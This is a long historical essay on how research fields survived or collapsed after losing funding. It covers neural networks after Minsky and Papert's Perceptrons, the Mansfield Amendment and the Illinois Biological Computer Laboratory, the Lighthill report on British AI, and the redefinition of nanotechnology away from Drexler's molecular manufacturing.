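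The two statements are partly compatible, since Minsky was describing the book's effect and Papert its purpose. But Papert also admitted that some hostility lay behind the work and that they wanted partly to stop money and effort going into applications they considered misleading, so readers had some reason to see the book as an attack on the field. Minsky's version also has a problem with dates. He told Olazaran that by the time SRI hired Raphael, in the mid-1960s, "the perceptron project was really dead".

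*Perceptrons* probably did more to keep new researchers out of the field than to drive existing ones away. Paul Werbos's experience as a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s supports this. He had developed a way to calculate how much each weight in a multilayer network contributes to its error. By his own account, he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the book's conclusions, and Minsky told him it was not promising. His thesis committee was not satisfied with a neural network application either, so his 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting. Werbos felt overlooked, which may have affected his memories, but Minsky, when interviewed himself, brought up Werbos unprompted and said he had not considered the idea practical.

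### How the field came back

A few scattered researchers continued to study neural networks in the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw in Europe, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Many of them worked on memory or the organisation of the brain, and had little to do with the main AI laboratories. Widrow's group even changed the full name of its adaline device from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element". AI as a whole was growing, so the neglect of neural networks was not part of a general loss of interest in intelligent machines. Membership of the main American interest group for AI nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, to 3,500, according to Communications of the ACM.

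In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a paper treating a neural network as a physical system. Its connections are equally strong in both directions, and each state of the network has an "energy". As units switch on and off, the energy falls until the network settles at a low point. If the low points correspond to stored memories, a partial or damaged pattern can lead the network to the complete one. This gave physicists a problem they could study with familiar mathematics, and many moved into the field. In 1985 Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley built on the analogy with the Boltzmann machine, a network with a learning rule for hidden units.

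The more influential solution was *backpropagation*, which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986. It appeared in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work by a group centred on the University of California, San Diego. David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently arrived at similar methods by 1985. Rosenblatt had even used the term "back-propagating" for an error correction procedure in 1962, but his units switched abruptly from off to on. A small change in a weight usually made no difference to the output, and occasionally made a large one, so there was no way to calculate which direction was better. Rumelhart and his colleagues replaced the abrupt threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve. Training then repeats four steps:

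1. Feed an example through the network and record every unit's output.
2. Compare the final outputs with the desired ones, which gives an error signal for each output unit.
3. Work backwards. To find a hidden unit's error signal, multiply the error signal of each unit it feeds by the weight of the connection between them, add the results, and multiply the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's curve.
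4. Change each weight in proportion to the signal it carried and the error signal of the unit it feeds.

Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units, with error signals of 0.4 and 0.1, through weights of 0.5 and −1. Multiplying each error signal by its weight and adding the results gives 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the slope of the hidden unit's curve is 0.25, its error signal is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The positive sign means that the unit should have been slightly more active, so the weights that feed it increase. One backward pass gives the error signals for every hidden unit and takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

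Training with this method can end at a set of weights that no small change improves, even though a much better set exists. Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that this rarely mattered in practice. Minsky and Papert were unconvinced, and in the 1988 edition of their book they pointed out that a network had needed 45,200 trials to learn parity for only four inputs. They warned that methods of this kind tend to fail on larger problems.

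This time their criticism did not deter people. Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had already trained a network called NETtalk to pronounce written English. It reached 95 per cent accuracy on a training text of 1,024 words and 78 per cent on a continuation it had not been trained on. A commercial system based on hand-written rules did better, but it had taken years to develop, whereas NETtalk had taken a summer. Sixty people attended a neural network meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985, and 1,500 attended one in San Diego two years later. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere counted the people publishing papers and estimated that the field grew from 200 researchers in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. At a 1986 meeting in Utah, a speaker mentioned work Widrow had done in 1963, and Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody there knew him.

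The San Diego group got its early money from a private funder, the System Development Foundation, and from the Navy's research office, which had declined to pay for Rosenblatt's larger machines. Small grants helped to produce the revival's main results before DARPA provided larger ones. A 1988 study for DARPA led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme, and DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months.

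### Would better computers have been enough?

Computing became much cheaper between the 1960s and the 1980s, and some people argue that neural networks could not have succeeded earlier, no matter what their supporters had discovered. Yovits took roughly this view of Rosenblatt's plans. Papert, however, argued that researchers could easily have run the influential 1980s experiments in 1970.

A rough calculation supports Papert. The network that learned parity had 25 adjustable numbers and needed perhaps 200 arithmetic operations per trial, or about 9 million over 45,200 trials. At 5,000 operations a second, a modest speed for a large computer in 1960, that would have taken half an hour. Exclusive-or took only 2,232 trials, which meets the standard of efficiency Minsky remembered from the 1960s, "a few thousand trials".

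The argument from hardware is stronger for useful applications. NETtalk had about 18,000 weights, less than three times as many as Minos, and took roughly 12 hours to train on a mid-1980s computer. On a machine fifty times slower, training would have taken about 25 days, and few neural network researchers could have obtained that much computer time. The SRI group did not get a digital computer until June 1964, while the symbolic AI laboratories had what Olazaran calls privileged access to such machines. Even with backpropagation, the field might have struggled to produce anything useful before 1980. But a working method for training several layers would have removed the main reason Widrow gave for leaving, and small demonstrations might have kept a few groups together until computers improved.

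### Two versions of the history

Supporters of symbolic AI wrote most of the early histories. When Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman compiled the main collection of early AI papers in 1963, they left out neural networks, whose progress they considered "barely discernible". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon counted the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach. Short accounts of the field came to portray Rosenblatt as a man who had made wild promises until two mathematicians exposed him, and rarely mentioned that he had published long lists of his machine's faults.

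After the revival, neural network researchers now said that a hostile and misleading book had shut down a promising field. Papert parodied this account as a version of Snow White in which he and Minsky were the huntsmen sent to kill the princess. They brought back a pig's heart instead of hers, because their theorems covered only single-layer networks, and she survived. DARPA's 1988 study, directed by Widrow, also dated the agency's rejection of neural networks to after Minsky and Papert's criticism of the perceptron. But ARPA had been backing symbolic AI since the early 1960s.

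Both versions treat *Perceptrons* as decisive, which suited both sides. Symbolic AI researchers could claim a mathematical victory, and neural network researchers had someone to blame for the lost years. Neither side had much reason to dwell on how the neural network groups themselves had become stuck.

Olazaran's account calls for some caution too. The American interviews took place in 1989, when neural networks were booming and Rosenblatt and Block were dead. Olazaran also worked in a school of sociology which holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, so he put great weight on allies, rhetoric and power. The interviews point to a more technical cause. Perceptron research stalled mainly because nobody could train more than one layer, and researchers' weak position with funders made it harder for them to wait for a solution.

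The field was less dormant than it looked from inside AI. Widrow's learning rule was in use in telephone equipment, and researchers in other disciplines who studied the brain or memory kept developing networks. But too few people in AI still worked on networks to take up a solution when one appeared, and twelve years passed between Werbos's thesis and the 1986 publication. Neural networks underlie the leading AI systems of 2026. Nobody could have predicted this from the field's grants or publications in 1975, but an observer could have seen that the field had a precisely stated problem that nobody had shown to be unsolvable.

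## Two funding cuts: the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report, 1969 to 1983

Richard O'Brien thought the Mansfield Amendment, an American law, had cost Frank Rosenblatt his grants, and Stuart Umpleby has blamed it for the end of Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois. British AI researchers similarly blame a 1972 report by the mathematician James Lighthill for cuts to their funding. Each account describes a *funding cliff*, a sudden loss of most of a field or laboratory's funding, like the one many AI safety researchers faced when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022. British AI recovered and the Illinois laboratory did not, so the loss of a main funder cannot by itself explain what happened to them.

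### What the Mansfield Amendment required

In November 1969 Congress passed the act authorising military procurement and research for fiscal 1970. A clause from Senator Mike Mansfield barred the Department of Defense from funding any research project without "a direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to take over much of the basic research that the armed forces were paying for at universities.

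Congress softened the rule a year later. The act for fiscal 1971 required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation" and left the judgement to the Secretary of Defense. An official who wanted to support a study of vision or language could easily have argued that it met this test.

Later accounts tend to describe a stricter law than Congress passed. The historian Albert Müller (2000), in *A Brief History of the BCL*, writes that military money could go only to projects that produced results with direct military applications. Olazaran quotes a similar summary by the science-policy writer David Dickson. The law did not require results, either in its original wording or after Congress relaxed it. But programme officers now had to defend each grant as militarily relevant, and a cautious one might refuse work that the law allowed. This could have happened even under the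 relaxed wording.

Agencies did not apply the Mansfield Amendment as a general ban on basic research. ARPA kept supporting the main AI laboratories, and in 1971 it started a five-year programme on speech understanding, which had obvious military uses. The Air Force paid for work at von Foerster's laboratory until September 1972, nearly three years after the amendment became law. Money was also getting scarcer for other reasons. Dickson dates the slowdown in American research funding to about 1965, before the amendment.

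### Rosenblatt's grants

O'Brien made his charge at a tribute to Rosenblatt in July 1971, saying that Rosenblatt's money had "melted like summer snow" within a few years. The amendment was then only twenty months old, so a decline that took a few years probably started before it. This fits Navy official Marvin Denicoff's recollection that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969.

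Denicoff also told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to get the money he needed from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that the amendment did not cover. Denicoff thought that funding programmes get 80 or 90 per cent of the progress they will ever get within a few years, and that the money then moves to the next exciting field. He had often heard researchers say that one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough.

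Rosenblatt was also at a disadvantage with military funders because he had taken part in some kind of peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. The Navy's research office worked with him anyway, but the disadvantage may have mattered more once officials had to tie research to military operations. The amendment may have ended his last grants, but it came too late to explain why he never got the large machine he wanted.

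### The end of the Biological Computer Laboratory

Von Foerster opened his laboratory in January 1958, inside the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department. In its first decade it did almost no teaching and paid its students out of research projects. The university covered only a fraction of the costs. The laboratory needed outside grants even to pay a secretary, according to Müller's *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*.

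Müller's list of sponsors contains 25 grants, of which 15 came from the Air Force. It gives dates but no amounts, so it shows how many grants were running at a given time, though not how much they were worth:

| Date | Grants running | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| January 1969 | 6 | Air Force (4), Army, Office of Education |
| December 1969 | 3 | Air Force (2), Office of Education |
| December 1970 | 1 | Air Force |
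| December 1972 | 0 | None |
| December 1973 | 1 | POINT, a San Francisco foundation |

The laboratory began losing contracts before the amendment became law. Three projects, on visual perception, cybernetics and a notation for movement, ended between March and August 1969 with no obvious successors. Officials may, however, have anticipated what Congress was going to do.

Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson supported unusual work at several universities through the information sciences directorate of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. They funded Ernst von Glasersfeld at the University of Georgia, whose contract ran out in December 1969. They telephoned to tell him that they wanted to renew it with more money and at least one more member of staff. But on 6 January 1970 he learned by telegram that there had been no money since December. He had three employees. The Air Force had forced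 out Wooster and Swanson and dissolved the directorate. Glasersfeld thought the main reason was that they were civilians in a military office.

Von Foerster described the consequences in letters to the philosopher Gotthard Günther, who worked on unconventional systems of logic at the laboratory. In July 1970 he was in Washington nearly every second week, looking for an office that would take over his projects. He wrote that old doors were being walled up and new ones stayed open only briefly. His staff worked past midnight and through weekends on proposals and reports. He was trying to get as many students as possible through their doctorates and into jobs so he would not have to support them the next year. In August the Air Force turned down Günther's proposal, which ended his grant.

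Müller's earlier history mainly blamed the amendment, but he later called the crisis an immediate result of the changes at the directorate. The evidence favours the later view, at least for the beginning of the crisis. If Wooster and Swanson made their promise to Glasersfeld shortly before his contract ran out, the amendment had already passed, so they cannot have thought that it prevented them from supporting such work. The same Air Force office also gave von Foerster a new grant that autumn, for a project on giving people direct access to information stored in computers. A military use for that project is easier to imagine than one for Günther's logic, so the amendment may have influenced which of the two proposals survived. The Air Force may also have dissolved the directorate partly because of the new law, in which case the two causes are not separate, but the letters do not settle this.

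The amendment does not directly explain why civilian agencies refused too. In July 1970 von Foerster and a colleague asked the Office of Education for $139,000 to continue a project on information retrieval, but support for the project ended that August. In 1972 his group asked the National Science Foundation for $917,841 over four years. By then the group wanted to put terminals in everyday places, where people could ask about social problems in ordinary language. The system would answer or reply with a question that brought the user closer to a solution, and it would store the questions in its database.

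Anonymous reviewers were scathing about the proposal. A specialist in perception thought the machines could not cope with what was already known about human cognition, and a reviewer who knew computers recommended a different programming language. Another, whose comments suggest a connection with MIT, found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". Müller sees this as the usual problem with interdisciplinary work, since each reviewer judged the proposal by the standards of one discipline. Von Foerster still believed decades later that the chances of success had been extremely good. But the reviewers had reason to doubt that the project was feasible. In 1972 the best program for conversing in English could discuss only coloured blocks on an imaginary table, and it ran slowly even on a large computer.

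By August 1972 von Foerster was paying his one remaining assistant himself. In May 1973 the last government office that had not yet refused him made it clear that it would. He told his wife that he did not want to spend his old age teaching elementary electrical engineering. He succeeded only with the POINT foundation, which he asked for $16,000. It supported a course and a book called *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* in 1973 and 1974.

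Von Foerster retired in 1974. He claimed that his department head sighed with relief at the news. He still had twelve graduate students, and nobody succeeded him as director. The laboratory offered its instruments to other laboratories, and two years later it had closed completely. About ten years after that, an interviewer found that nobody at the university remembered it.

Müller concludes that the decline "was due to a lack of funding only". Lack of money certainly closed the laboratory, but his own evidence shows why new money was so hard to find. The laboratory's early work included studies of white blood cells, but it later moved towards the theory of knowledge, which few people in an engineering college valued. Around 1970, parents protested about a student course's catalogue that mentioned drugs, and von Foerster had to justify himself at a hearing. The laboratory also depended heavily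 on him personally. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, a frequent guest, could not remember any meeting of the whole staff. Von Foerster talked to each group and understood them all, but the groups did not all understand one another.

### Why Britain commissioned the Lighthill report

Edinburgh was the main centre of British AI. According to the University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh*, the work there began in 1963, when Donald Michie set up a small group in a flat. Michie had been a wartime codebreaker and was then Reader in Surgical Science. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, helped pay for the department that followed.

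By the early 1970s the council was worried that British AI research was not delivering the promised results, and members of the department were quarrelling over administrative work and access to computers. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that the university considered moving the group of Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the department's leaders, into a separate department. Edinburgh also wanted a DEC-10, an expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used.

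The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to Lighthill in September 1971. Lighthill held Newton's old chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluids. He had no background in AI, but the council wanted an outsider because it already had plenty of advice from specialists. His survey appeared in the collection that the council published, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). In it, he called the survey a "highly personal view" after two months of reading and talking to people. He later charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

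Lighthill was not fully independent of the council. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's and Michie's papers to show that the council steered the report before Lighthill wrote it. Agar also traces the report's criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. The council could therefore have predicted what he would think of general research on intelligence, and need not have told him what to conclude.

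### Lighthill's argument

Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had clear aims and respectable if disappointing records. Category B was building robots, which he called a "bridge" between A and C. His definition of a robot covered any program that imitated human abilities without doing useful work, including programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks.

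Lighthill argued that if category B failed as a bridge, AI was not really a single field. Researchers on automation had more in common with control engineers than with people who modelled the brain, and councils and universities could treat the two separately. He predicted that over the next 25 years each would move closer to its neighbouring disciplines, while work in category B would lose prestige and then money. He made no costed recommendations, and the published version left out his comments on particular British projects.

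Lighthill singled out one general reason for the disappointments, the *combinatorial explosion*. A program that stores 20 facts and looks for useful groups of three has 1,140 groups to try. With 200 facts, it has more than 1.3 million. Planning ahead has the same difficulty. With ten choices at every step, a program looking six steps ahead has a million sequences to examine. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time. He therefore thought that faster machines would not rescue general methods.

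A program can avoid the explosion by ignoring most of the choices. If a rule of thumb, or *heuristic*, picks out the two most promising choices at each step, the program can look twenty steps ahead by examining about a million sequences. But Lighthill pointed out that such rules came from people who knew the subject. Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, succeeded because its designers had stored a great deal of detailed chemistry in it. That knowledge was no help with chess or translation. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs, and Lighthill credited most of their skill to the people who had worked out how to score a position.

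Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could hold a conversation about blocks on a table, was the strongest counterexample to Lighthill's argument and had restored some researchers' optimism. Lighthill praised it at length, but thought the combinatorial explosion would prevent anyone from extending its methods to a much wider subject.

Chess later provided an ambiguous test of Lighthill's views. In 1997, 25 years after he wrote his report, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. The machine relied on enormous speed and on scoring rules that human experts had helped tune, much as Lighthill had described, but it was far stronger than his tone had suggested any such program would be.

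### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, commented on the report in the same volume. He agreed that the council should support good work in categories A and C, but wanted B to stand for "basic" research. He thought this research had a clear aim of its own, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and to describe them formally. He doubted that the other two categories could flourish without it.

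John McCarthy made the same objection more bluntly in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that Lighthill's three categories leave out AI's main scientific activity, the study of problems and information for their own sake. How to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If this is right, it was a mistake to judge AI research only by its contributions to industry or biology.

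McCarthy was also unimpressed by the argument from combinatorial explosion, since AI researchers had recognised the problem from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general heuristics for proving theorems. But the need to give programs detailed knowledge did not surprise him, because much AI research was about how to represent knowledge in a computer. Lighthill had contrasted AI's record with an automatic landing system built by conventional engineers. McCarthy replied that this system had radio signals and a clear, straight runway, and that a machine would need AI if it had to find an unprepared dirt strip and avoid the cows on it.

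McCarthy's reply shows that Lighthill had misunderstood what many AI researchers were trying to do, but it is weaker evidence that they were succeeding. McCarthy complained that colleagues often wrote papers announcing that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked or what anyone could learn from it. Others kept proposing general schemes of intelligence and attaching dates to them. He judged the field "only moderately successful", with solid progress faster than in most social sciences but slower than in many physical sciences. He also lost a £250 bet on how much chess programs would improve by 1978.

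Michie complained that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too quickly and had consulted too few AI researchers, especially abroad. He was still saying so in the 1980s. Agar found the dispute ironic because Michie had drawn a map of the field much like Lighthill's in a survey for the council in the mid-1960s. Michie's map was a dumbbell, with advanced computing at one end, computer studies of the nervous system at the other, and a bridge with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the two maps are so alike that Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

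British experts did not unite behind Michie. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. Longuet-Higgins thought AI was valuable mainly for what it could reveal about the human mind, and objected only that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. Support came from the United States. Nils Nilsson and ten others wrote to Flowers in May 1973, and Charles Rosen, who had led the neural network group at SRI, wrote two weeks later.

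### Was there an AI winter?

The usual story is that Lighthill's report brought on the first "AI winter", a collapse of money and confidence in the 1970s. An overview published with the online text by Lighthill and colleagues supports this for Britain, describing a "massive loss of confidence" among academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Work on robots suffered most. The Edinburgh group had to stop developing Freddy, a robot that had learned to assemble simple wooden models from a heap of parts.

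In a 1982 study, Fleck reported damage to robotics and to the field's prestige, but also found that some of the money had moved to cognitive science, which uses computer models to study the mind. According to the same online overview, AI research in Britain continued, but the next attempt at a major programme did not come until 1982.

Michie wrote in *Lighthill 17 years on* that the Lighthill report had led to a "shotgun divorce" between the researchers who studied the mind and those who built useful systems. Lighthill had forecast something close to this. Since the council had asked for his advice on whom to fund, his forecast may have helped cause the split.

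In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his report "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines. Lighthill had a motive to believe this, but his account is plausible on one point, because the department's quarrels were older than the report. Some of what people later blamed on him might have happened without him.

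There is little sign of an AI winter outside Britain. In his 2023 history column for *Communications of the ACM*, Thomas Haigh argued that the first AI winter did not happen, citing among other evidence that membership of the main American AI interest group nearly tripled after 1973. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and some laboratories did lose grants, but a field in general collapse is unlikely to have attracted so many new people. The evidence fits a British cut that hurt robotics badly and other AI research less, while AI in America was growing.

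British AI regained its funding because of the Fifth Generation project, which the Japanese government started in the early 1980s to build computers for AI. Japan chose to base these computers on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Edinburgh had become a centre of this research in the 1970s, and its version of the logic programming language Prolog had spread to laboratories abroad. In September 1982 the British council held a meeting to plan research on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that avoided the term "artificial intelligence". The meeting's conclusions became part of the Alvey programme, a £350 million effort by government and industry that began in 1983. Needham, who had agreed with Lighthill ten years earlier, co-wrote a review that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

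### Why AI outlived its cut

Eight sponsors had paid for work at the Illinois laboratory between 1958 and 1970, though never all at once, and by the end of 1970 only the Air Force was left. British AI seemed almost as vulnerable because it depended heavily on the Science Research Council, but it was protected because the council cut only some kinds of AI and continued to support others. An Edinburgh researcher could move from robots to language or vision and still apply to the council. Von Foerster's projects all came from the Illinois laboratory and shared its reputation, so a reviewer who disliked one proposal was likely to dislike the next.

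Permanent posts also made a difference. Edinburgh had made AI a department, and after the report the university reorganised the subject instead of closing it. It did so even though other departments resented AI, which Fleck thought was in large part because the department put research ahead of teaching. At Illinois, von Foerster's chair belonged to electrical engineering. Ashby and Günther had also held professorships at the laboratory, but Ashby left in 1972 and Günther had turned to Hamburg when his grant ended.

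AI researchers also shared LISP and Prolog, which made it easier to move between laboratories. Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate under Longuet-Higgins in Edinburgh in 1972, then worked at Sussex and later in San Diego, where he helped revive neural networks. The Illinois group had built ingenious machines, including one that could count the objects in front of it, but few other laboratories used them. Von Foerster's lectures spread the group's ideas to family therapists, management consultants and German sociologists, none of whom needed a laboratory.

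British AI had all of these advantages, and all of them were weak at Illinois, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. It is also uneven, because British AI was a national branch of an international field and Illinois was a single laboratory. British AI might have recovered much later if Japan had chosen a different technology.

Michie is a closer match for von Foerster. Both built laboratories through energy and personal contacts, and both lost their main line of research when a funder changed its mind. Michie accepted early retirement from Edinburgh in 1982 and helped to found a new institute in Glasgow. The department he left still had staff and students, and within a year it had money from the Alvey programme.

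## Molecular manufacturing and the change in what nanotechnology meant, 1981 to today

Molecular manufacturing is a proposal to build products by positioning molecules so that each one bonds exactly where the designer wants it. Its supporters called it "nanotechnology" in the 1980s. They relied mostly on private donations and had no large government grants to lose, but the name came to refer mainly to other work. Congress authorised more than $800 million for nanotechnology for 2005, and most of the researchers working under that name had other aims.

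The proposal came from Eric Drexler, an American engineer who started out in the movement for settling space. He worked as a research assistant for Gerard O'Neill, the physicist behind a 1974 meeting at Princeton on manufacturing in space. The historian Patrick McCray recounts in *California Dreamin'* that POINT, the foundation that paid for von Foerster's last course, also gave seed money to that meeting. In the late 1970s Drexler's interest moved from asteroid mining to molecules.

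### Starting from proteins

Chipmakers carve small structures out of larger blocks of material, so they handle atoms in bulk. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed building from single molecules instead, because living cells already do so. A ribosome builds a protein by joining amino acids in the order that a gene specifies. Engineers would first learn to design new proteins, then combine them into simple machines that could hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot. Those machines would build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials, and these could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

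The advantage of such machines is that they could control where molecules react. Suppose a large molecule has ten identical sites and a chemist wants to attach a group only to the fourth. Molecules in a solution collide at random, so the groups will attach to all the sites or an arbitrary few unless the chemist can protect the other nine. A machine could hold the group against the fourth site and keep it away from the rest.

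In 1981 chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, which seemed to rule out designing new ones. Drexler replied that an engineer can choose proteins that fold predictably and does not need to understand the rest. With 20 kinds of amino acid, there are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible proteins that are 1,000 amino acids long. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would be 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. Natural proteins are also unusually hard to predict, because evolution favours proteins that work, whether or not their folding is predictable.

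Drexler was less specific about the machines. He argued by analogy, matching ordinary motors, bearings and cables to parts of living cells, and he thought a sceptic would have to find a general principle that ruled such machines out. Such an argument can show that a goal breaks no known law, but not which experiment a chemist should do first.

### From *Engines of Creation* to *Nanosystems*

Drexler presented the idea to a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Its central device was the *assembler*, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle compare to an industrial robot in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Assemblers could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Drexler expected them to make manufacturing clean, extend human life and open up space, but warned that machines able to copy themselves could threaten all life on Earth.

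In the same year, Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California. Their strongest supporters worked in computing. John Walker, of the design software company Autodesk, and Mitch Kapor, a founder of Lotus, gave the institute credibility and money. Ordinary programmers who had grown rich from selling shares sent a few thousand dollars each. Peterson told McCray that such people loved the idea that they could "do with atoms what you can do with bits". Marvin Minsky wrote the introduction to *Engines of Creation* and supervised Drexler's doctorate at MIT. Nils Nilsson, formerly of the neural network group at SRI, sponsored a course that Drexler taught at Stanford in 1988.

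Drexler's thesis became *Nanosystems* (1992), which supplied the detailed analysis that the popular book had lacked. One of its calculations concerns how fast very small machines could work. If a factory robot with a one-metre arm completes one movement a second, an arm a million times shorter whose tip travels at the same speed completes a million, because each movement covers a millionth of the distance. Drexler calculated that well-chosen chemical reactions could roughly match this pace. A still smaller arm, made of ten million atoms and adding ten at each step, would then handle its own weight in parts every second, far faster than a conventional factory does.

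The arithmetic of scaling is sound, but the conclusion also depends on the chemistry. At a million steps a second, an arm that makes one mistake in a million steps misplaces a part every second. Drexler's analysis suggested that errors could be as rare as they are in a computer's switches, but nobody had built an arm to measure the error rate.

*Nanosystems* won a publishers' award for the best computer science book of 1992. Since nobody could make the devices, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory and a nearby NASA centre simulated them on computers. Simulation gave the field a method of sorts, but few chemists needed it for their own work.

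### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers were physically impossible. Many nearby atoms shift when a chemical bond forms, and Smalley assumed that a machine would need a separate "finger" to control each one. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, there would not be room for enough of them. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that some atoms would bond to the finger carrying them, and the finger could not release them.

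Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003. That December, a chemists' magazine printed it with three further letters and an introduction by Baum, under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed moving atoms one by one. He argued that an assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together, and that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

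Smalley accepted the point about enzymes and based a new objection on it. Enzymes, he wrote, work only in water, and nothing that works in water can make steel, silicon or most other materials that modern technology needs. If Drexler had in mind an equally precise chemistry without water, that chemistry had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would control conveyors and positioning devices, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would do the work of a solvent. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the angle, the reactants or the target. A diagram printed with the letters shows a tool depositing a carbon atom. The tool presses the carbon into a strained molecule until the two bond. It then twists a quarter turn, which breaks half of the double bond between the carbon and the tool, and pulls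 away to break the other half.

Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one, because the intended reaction requires all the atoms involved to move along a particular path. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short".

Drexler answered the fat fingers objection as Smalley first stated it. The diagram also offers an answer on paper to the sticky fingers problem, though only an experiment could show whether a real tool would let go reliably. Smalley's claim about water was too strong. The National Research Council noted in *A Matter of Size* (2006) that a protein complex in photosynthesis works outside a watery environment, and Drexler's 1981 paper had treated machines that need water as a step towards machines that do not. But neither man could establish how many useful reactions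 position alone can control. Drexler had no experiment to show that his reactions would work, and Smalley offered no calculation to rule them out. Smalley was wrong to take the lack of a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea was impossible.

### How the name changed hands

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a national programme of nanoscale research, in January 2000. Congress passed a law in 2003 that gave the existing programme a statutory basis. Open Philanthropy's study incorrectly dates the programme's creation to 2003, under President Bush. The National Research Council gives the correct date, 2000.

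The scientists who planned the initiative largely ignored Drexler, according to McCray, and public fears about nanotechnology soon gave them a practical reason to keep their distance. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published a widely read essay about the dangers of new technologies, and in 2002 Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* introduced a mass audience to the possible dangers of nanotechnology. Smalley, who had campaigned for a national programme for years, worried that such fears would erode public support. He had recently read the 30 best essays from a competition for Houston schoolchildren and found that nearly half of the writers assumed self-replicating "nanobots" were possible. In his last letter, he accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children".

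By then the word "nanotechnology" had two meanings, which Keiper (2003) tried to separate in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*. Drexler had started to write "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion. Politicians may not have noticed the difference. An article in the journal *The New Atlantis* argued that when lawmakers discussed the industrial promise of nanotechnology, they were thinking of Drexler's version rather than products such as stain-free trousers. If so, Drexler's vision helped to raise money for other people's research, but it is hard to know what the lawmakers had in mind.

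The House of Representatives at first asked for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?*, leaders of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, told Senator John McCain's staff that this part of the bill was troublesome. The final text replaced molecular manufacturing with "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Chemists already knew that self-assembly worked. When a journalist asked the alliance's Mark Modzelewski whether the study might still cover some molecular manufacturing, he answered, "knowing the parties influencing the study, I doubt it", in a passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

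Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) on 3 December, two days after the cover date of the magazine that carried the Drexler and Smalley letters. Congress defined nanotechnology as work at the atomic and molecular levels to create materials, devices and systems with new properties, which was broad enough to include both a better coating and one of Drexler's factories. It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, with 87 per cent for the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, but reserved none of it for molecular manufacturing. Congress also ordered a study of responsible development that could cover whether "self-replicating nanoscale machines" needed rules, although it had dropped the question of whether anyone could build them.

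This redefinition took no grants away from Drexler's supporters, who had never had many, but it hurt them in ways that are harder to measure. Anyone who wanted public money for positional assembly now had to compete in a funding category that chemists and materials scientists dominated, and a donor could easily have believed that the government was already paying for Drexler's idea.

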